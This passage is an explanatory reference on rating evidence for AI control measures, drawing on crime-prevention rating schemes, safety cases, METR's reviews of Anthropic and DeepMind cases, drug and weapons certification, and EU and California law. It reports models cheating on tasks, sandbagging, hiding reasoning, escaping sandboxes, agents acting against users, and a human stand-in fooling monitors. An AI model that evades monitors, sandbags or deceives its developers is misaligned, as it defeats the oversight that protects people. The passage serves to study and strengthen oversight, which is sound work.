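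### What happened with counter-terrorism

Terrorist attacks are much rarer and more severe than burglaries and robberies, so research on preventing them is a better guide to how well a rating scheme would work for AI catastrophes. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) systematically reviewed this research for the Campbell Collaboration in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. They used level 3 of the Maryland Scale as a rough minimum. They explained that requiring randomised trials would have been impractical, partly because it would have left them with nothing to report.

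Lum and colleagues found more than 20,000 works on terrorism, of which 354 appeared at least to discuss an evaluation. After closer reading, they narrowed these to 80, then to 21 that made some attempt to link a measure to an outcome. Ten of those reached level 3 or its equivalent. They kept seven, all of which tracked the number of attacks over time.

The best-known measure in the seven studies was airport screening, including the metal detectors that airports introduced in 1973. Hijackings fell by an average of about 6 per period (three months in most of the studies), while other attacks, such as bombings and hostage-taking, rose by an average of about 7. All the screening results together showed no significant change. Lum and colleagues warn that these averages are only illustrative, because they combine different kinds of events and different lengths of time. Still, they suggest that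 some attackers switched methods.

A study that counted only hijackings could score as high on the Maryland Scale as one that counted every kind of attack. EMMIE does better because its effect dimension covers unintended results. A lab that tests a classifier should likewise count harmful actions by every route, including those the classifier doesn't cover.

Lum and colleagues dropped three medical studies from the ten that reached level 3: a simulation of vaccination against smallpox, a test on monkeys of a treatment for nerve agents, and a study of a test for anthrax antibodies. They did so because the three were not a fair sample of medical research and needed medical expertise to interpret. A paper on tamper-evident seals, by a Los Alamos team that specialises in finding ways to defeat security devices, was among the 21 but did not reach level 3, even though it assessed real devices and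 the smallpox study only simulated an epidemic. By the same standard, an AI lab's sealed experiments would probably reach level 3 and its red-team tests would not.

Later researchers have found more studies, but not many more trials that measure terrorism. Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, screened 63,763 records to map the evidence from 2002 to 2021. They included 70 studies: 16 randomised trials, 52 strong non-randomised studies and two systematic reviews. The rise from 7 studies in the 2006 review to 70 does not measure progress, because the map is not a formal update of that review. It covers only measures that involve the police, courts or prisons, and its entry requirements are different.

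Only 20 of the 70 studies measured an outcome related to terrorism, a category that includes citizens' willingness to report it. Apparently just two of those were randomised trials. Seven trials measured how well investigators did their work, such as whether they could tell when someone was lying. Sydes and colleagues also included many studies of organisational outcomes such as cooperation between agencies. Researchers seem to have used their strongest methods mostly on outcomes that are common and easy to count. AI researchers have the same incentive to run large trials on opened files.

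Campbell Collaboration's *Campbell title registrations to date* (2024) lists two further planned reviews from August 2024, one on deterring terrorism in wealthy countries and one on protecting crowded places.

### Rating the evidence on AI control measures

The table applies both schemes to the main kinds of evidence on AI control measures. The ratings are this reference's judgement, and each is the best that a well-run study of that kind could get. "None" means the design has no comparison to rate on the Maryland Scale. The last four columns show how much a study would typically reveal about the other EMMIE dimensions.

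| Evidence | Maryland level | Effect it can estimate | Mechanism | Moderators | Implementation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | None | None, only a limit on harm with the measure on | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Red-team test, measure always on | None | Miss rate in the test | Much | Some | Little | Some |
| Sealed test, measure on or off by lot | 5 | Harm prevented in the test | Much | Much | Little | Some |
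| Planted cases | None | Miss rate at work, for attacks like those planted | Some | Some | Much | Much |
| Stepped-wedge rollout | 5 | Precursor events prevented at work | Some | Some | Much | Much |
| Synthetic control | 3 | Precursor events prevented in one division | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Accidental gap | 4 | Precursor events prevented during the gap | Little | Little | Much | Little |
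| Replay, with and without the measure | 5 | Harm prevented from one starting point | Much | Some | Some | Little |

Many real studies would fall short of these levels. An accidental gap reaches level 4 only if it left some sessions protected and did not depend on the risk. Anthropic's eleven-month gap affected whole platforms, so it would reach level 1 at most. Scoring an old transcript with a new monitor, without restarting the agent, doesn't fit any level. A replay study can reach level 5 by running a single incident 1,000 times, half of them with the new safeguard, but it would give a precise result for only that incident.

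Implementation and cost are easiest to study in live operation. A monitor's cost is mostly reviewers' time and the work that false alarms delay, and a lab can measure both during a stepped-wedge rollout. Evidence gets EMMIE's top score for cost only if it separates costs by who bears them. That standard would suit AI well, since failures mostly hurt people outside the lab.

### Why the Maryland level can mislead

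A randomised sealed test can score 5, the top score on the Maryland Scale, and still produce a result that is wrong for deployment. For example, a lab might run 1,000 sealed sessions and switch the monitor on in a random half. If harm occurs in 100 of the 500 sessions without the monitor and 10 of the 500 with it, the monitor prevented 90% of the harm in the test, with a 95% interval from 81% to 95%.

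Suppose that half of all real attacks are of a kind the test didn't include, and that the monitor stops only 20% of those. If both kinds do equal harm, the monitor prevents 55% of the harm in real use. That is far outside the trial's interval, even though nobody made a mistake in the trial. A level 3 study of live sessions might be off by 10 percentage points because of a confounder and still be much closer to 55%. In that case, a lab that chose the study with the higher level would get the less accurate estimate.

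The red-team test has the opposite problem, because it can be good evidence of cause and effect but has no Maryland level at all. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so an evaluator of police patrols needs a comparison group to know what would have happened without them. When a classifier blocks a command that was about to copy a file, it is usually obvious that the file would otherwise have been copied. That inference is wrong if something else would have stopped the attempt, as may have been the case in the simulated bank, but a lab can check for this with a few unblocked runs in a sealed environment.

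Red-team tests measure something different from trials, so it would be a mistake to rate them level 1 just because no other level fits. It is more sensible to leave the Maryland column blank and judge each test on how far its miss rate carries over to real attacks.

The mechanism and moderator dimensions of EMMIE help most with this. If the lab knows that its monitor works by reading the agent's written reasoning, it can predict that the monitor will work less well on a model that writes down less of its reasoning. Moderator studies can check the prediction by running the same attacks with several models, tasks and session lengths. In the example of the 1,000 sealed sessions, if the lab had listed the kinds of attack that the monitor should catch before running the trial, it might have noticed that half of them were missing from the test.

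EMMIE's implementation dimension covers gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Its highest score requires evidence on how closely practice follows the plan. For a monitor, that evidence is the share of sessions it checked and the share of its flags that reached a person.

### What an AI scheme would have to add

Neither scheme scores the strength of the attacker, since the offenders in a policing study are usually much like those the police will face next year. In an AI test, the attacker may be last year's model, or a red team that had only two days to work. The schemes also don't rate how realistic a test is, because most police research takes place on real streets, and they don't give older evidence a lower rating. Sherman's team could reasonably use evaluations from the 1970s, but a result on an AI monitor can be out of date within weeks.

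These could become three more scores from 0 to 4, in the style of EMMIE. The table gives one possible wording for the bottom, middle and top of each.

| | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker strength | The evaluators did not describe the attacker | They described it, but it was weaker than the real one in skill, access or effort | They have evidence that it at least matched the real one in all three |
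| Test realism | The scenario was plainly artificial | It was plausible, but nobody measured how behaviour differs at work | The test used real work, or behaviour in it matched behaviour at work |
| Expiry | The report names no model or monitor version | It names the versions but has no plan to repeat the test | Any relevant change triggers a new test before the lab relies on the result again |

Raters should judge realism from the point of view of whoever could recognise the test. In a sealed environment this is the agent, and with planted cases it is the monitor and the human reviewers.

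Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts might score 3 for realism because it used real traffic, but perhaps 1 for attacker strength because METR's tester found a much stronger attack. It would also score about 1 for expiry because Anthropic keeps changing the filters. Averaging these scores would hide the weak attacker, which is a good reason to follow Johnson and colleagues and publish every score.

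The expiry score matters most for a lab that releases models quickly. In AISI's sandbox tests, the rate of undetected escapes at least tripled with Mythos 5.2. If each new model tripled another monitor's miss rate, a rate of 1% would become 9% after two releases. A lab should therefore retest a monitor whenever it introduces a new agent model, changes the monitor's instructions, or gives the agents wider permissions, and whenever someone publishes a successful attack. A fixed date for retesting is a useful backstop, since attackers can also improve without the lab knowing.

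Whoever assigns the scores needs access to the underlying records. Lum and colleagues could not see classified government evaluations, so they may have missed some that met their standard. Outsiders who rate AI control measures from published summaries would have the same difficulty, and a lab that rates its own evidence has an interest in the result. CrimeSolutions' practice of using two reviewers would help only if at least one came from outside the lab and could read the session logs.

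## From separate studies to a decision to deploy

A lab deciding whether to release a model may have a red-team result, some planted cases, a few replays and a year of logs. None of these alone shows that the release is safe, and high ratings for every study would not show this either, because the studies test different things. The usual way to combine them is a safety case, whose top claim specifies the system, the setting and the acceptable level of risk. Sub-claims, each supported by evidence, together imply the top claim. A good safety case also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would make a claim fail if true.

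Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft, but having a safety case guarantees little. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

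### An argument with three links

Suppose the six-division lab wants to use a new agent model for three months. Before any testing, it writes down its main claim that it will stop at least 80% of any attempts by an agent to copy confidential files to an outside server. Three things have to go right for the lab to stop an attempt.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the session | Coverage check: the monitor read 99% of listed sessions | Some sessions are on no list |
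| The monitor flags the attempt | Red-team test: it flagged 285 of 300 attacks | The real agent attacks more skilfully than the red team |
| A reviewer acts in time | Planted cases: reviewers acted on 270 of 300 flagged transcripts quickly enough | Reviewers recognise the planted transcripts |

The lab should stop about 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 85%, of attempts. Sampling error alone gives a range from about 81% to 89%, so the claim barely holds. The multiplication is valid only if each rate applies to the cases the previous link passed on. If the real attacks that reach reviewers are subtler than the planted ones, the 90% is too high.

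None of the three studies can replace another. The red team sent its attacks directly to the monitor, so its results don't measure coverage. A check that found complete coverage would not show that the monitor detects attacks.

Now suppose agents can start other agents, which never appear on the list of sessions. If half of all attempts come from these unlisted agents, the lab stops 42% of attempts instead of 85%, so the top claim is false even though all three results are still correct. Anthropic's classifier gap was a false link of this kind.

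When a top claim needs every sub-claim to be true, the doubts add up. Ten sub-claims held with 95% confidence each could leave as much as a 50% chance that at least one is false. Some arguments are sturdier because one claim still limits the risk if another is false. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rests on eight claims. One is that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which matters only if the first claim is wrong. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of mitigation leave a 0.8% chance of unmitigated misalignment. But a model that can hide its goals from Anthropic's tests may also be good at evading Anthropic's monitors. If mitigation would work only 20% of the time against such a model,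 the chance of unmitigated misalignment doubles to 1.6%.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this type. Its first, a pilot report released in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Its general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

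METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that a model might act on a simple misaligned motive without writing out any reasoning, and so leave no evidence. The exchange improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic said it largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern.

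METR accepted the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6 too, but had more doubts about the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict of "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios. It had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. The reasoning about three of the eight routes to catastrophe in the risk report relied on the same alignment assessment, so METR marked it down for all three.

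METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is short, and most customers give a model little chance to sabotage Anthropic's own research. A developer also can't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

The same problem is clearer in the February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research, which considers whether AI could take over research and development and so lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as reassuring. Five employees initially gave higher answers. After Anthropic followed up with them, none affirmed that the model met the threshold,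 though one never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

A METR researcher also tested one link directly by working inside Anthropic for three weeks as a stand-in for a misaligned model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion depends on models having to write their plans down, and AISI's December results suggest that they increasingly don't.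 An annual review would be too slow to catch such a change. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, which also uncovered new vulnerabilities.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

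For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for faults in the safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind and worked mostly from public documents. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its own weak points, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. The case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

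The first step of the argument has a serious weakness. In 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents and involved no stealth. A model with access to a similar system might only need to get one bad change through review, which is much easier than matching the stealth of a top expert.

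Barrett and colleagues also built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case. One attacks its reliance on behavioural tests:

- The tests show what a model did on particular tasks, but the safety claim is that it lacks a dangerous ability.
- DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.
- The situational-awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested.
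- Tools and accumulated memory might make the deployed system more capable than the one DeepMind tested.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot justify such a high-stakes deployment decision on their own. They rate the test results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment.

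They reached those ratings by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why sandbagging matters so much. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails the tests 99% of the time, and a model with the ability deliberately fails them 90% of the time. An observer who initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability should lower that estimate only to 4.6% after the model fails. Sandbagging would also defeat both halves of DeepMind's second step, because a model could deliberately underperform on the stealth tests and the awareness tests.

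Barrett and colleagues in places demand proof that a model is not sandbagging, which is probably a standard that nobody can meet at present. A developer can still make sandbagging less plausible by training a copy of the model to do as well as possible on the tests. Following the other two counter-cases, the developer could also make its argument less dependent on the tests by describing how human oversight works in practice and by providing evidence about the organisation as well as the product, which regulators of aircraft and medical devices also ask for.

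### Approving a drug without a human trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires trials in patients before it approves a drug. Nobody can run such a trial for smallpox, which no longer infects anyone, and deliberately exposing volunteers to nerve gas would be unethical. Since 2002, the FDA's Animal Rule has let it approve treatments for such threats based on animal studies of whether they work. Companies still have to test the drug's safety in people, and must study its benefits in patients if an emergency makes that possible.

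The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox under this rule in 2018. More than 90% of monkeys infected with monkeypox survived on an adequate dose, as did a similar share of rabbits infected with a related virus, and 359 healthy volunteers took the drug in a safety trial. Outbreaks of mpox, the human disease caused by the monkeypox virus, later allowed trials in patients. In a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tecovirimat did not make lesions heal faster. Smallpox is a different disease, so this doesn't show the drug would fail against it, but it does warn that animal results can carry over poorly to people. Results from a sealed AI test could likewise carry over poorly to deployment.

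### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test in 1992, after more than a thousand, and has since certified its weapons for over three decades without another. Engineers take apart a sample of weapons each year, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and check computer models against the old test data. The heads of the three weapons laboratories assess the stockpile each year and report whether they think a new explosive test is necessary. The law requires each of them to have a red team challenge the assessment.

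The laboratories compare a weapon's margin $M$, which is how far its expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, with the uncertainty $U$ in that estimate. They want $M/U$ to be comfortably above 1. In the six-division lab's example, the expected stopping rate of 85% is about 5 percentage points above the required 80%, and sampling error is about 4 points, so the ratio is about 1.2. If evaluators think a more skilful attacker could lower the rate by another 10 points, the uncertainty rises to about 14 points and the ratio falls to about a third. The lab should then postpone the release or limit what a successful attempt could achieve, for instance by removing the agents' access to the confidential files.

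AI evidence meets some of the two fields' conditions much better than others:

| Field | Condition | How far AI control evidence meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Rule | Scientists understand how the harm happens and how the drug prevents it | Largely for access limits, partly for monitors |
| Animal Rule | The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as people do, or in one very well-understood species | Labs can test several models, but don't know how well these predict a real saboteur |
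| Animal Rule | The animal outcome is clearly related to the benefit in people, usually survival | Better for copying a dummy file than for opening a forbidden one |
| Animal Rule | The data allow doctors to choose an effective human dose | Labs can measure coverage and alarm thresholds in live traffic |
| Animal Rule | Follow-up studies take place when they become possible | Planted cases and incident reviews can do this |
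| Stockpile | Weapons stay close to designs that engineers have tested | Not met, since models change every few months |
| Stockpile | The margin exceeds the uncertainty | Only for links that labs can measure |
| Stockpile | Experts reassess every year and a separate team challenges them | Partly met by risk reports and outside reviews |

The lack of past full tests is the hardest gap to make up for. Weapons designers can check a simulation against a thousand real explosions, but AI labs have no catastrophes to check theirs against. Past incidents are the nearest substitute, and they are few and mostly mild. An AI version of the Animal Rule would also need a condition for evaluation awareness, which the original lacks because a toxin doesn't behave differently in a laboratory.

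### What makes the evidence credible to outsiders

A lab can write a persuasive argument from selected evidence, so outsiders need a way to check it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most claims AI companies make about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can disagree with their judgement. Anthropic, however, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that publishing everything could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, and it offers evaluators deep access instead.

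A lab's predictions are most informative when it writes them down before seeing the results. METR complained that Anthropic had never indicated how much misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals, so it was unclear which result could have changed the conclusion. Labs can also change their thresholds. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that can "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a lab that revises a threshold should report its results against both versions. Prompt outside checks would also help. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed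 that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reviewers also need the raw records. METR learned from private correspondence about Opus 4.6 that one of Anthropic's sabotage experiments had flaws and that a scan for risky training tasks had failed on 4% of them. It could not have learned either from the finished report. Access has varied a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

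Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement more than Cotra would like, so METR's independence matters. METR relies on donations, but its work also depends on access to AI companies' models, and the companies could withdraw that access.

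Unfavourable results have to be public as well. A monitor that misses 10% of attacks has only a 4% chance of catching all 30 attacks in a test, but a lab that ran 20 such tests would have a 58% chance of getting at least one perfect score to publish. Registering every test beforehand would prevent this selective publication. Outside bodies can also collect failures across companies, as METR did in a report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

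Every safety case should state when it expires. The evidence in Anthropic's August report stops at 15 July, and thezvi thinks this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR's November verdict covers the same July models. Any change that requires retesting a monitor could also suspend the safety case, and the lab could restrict the agents until it has repeated the affected tests. The lab would not have to redo the whole case, because a new monitor does not affect the evidence on access limits.

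### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to define acceptable levels of risk in advance, with a safety margin for uncertainty about their safeguards, and to make the safeguards robust against people trying to get round them. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case with its defeaters. Signatories must involve qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, though the public may see only a summary of a report.

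California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on publication. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and use outside evaluators. The framework must also cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. When developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

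SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't require an independent audit, and neither it nor the EU code sets a minimum catch rate or prescribes a method for estimating the rate. Under SB 53, a developer could accurately describe a weak monitor, publish its reasons for relying on it, and still release the model.
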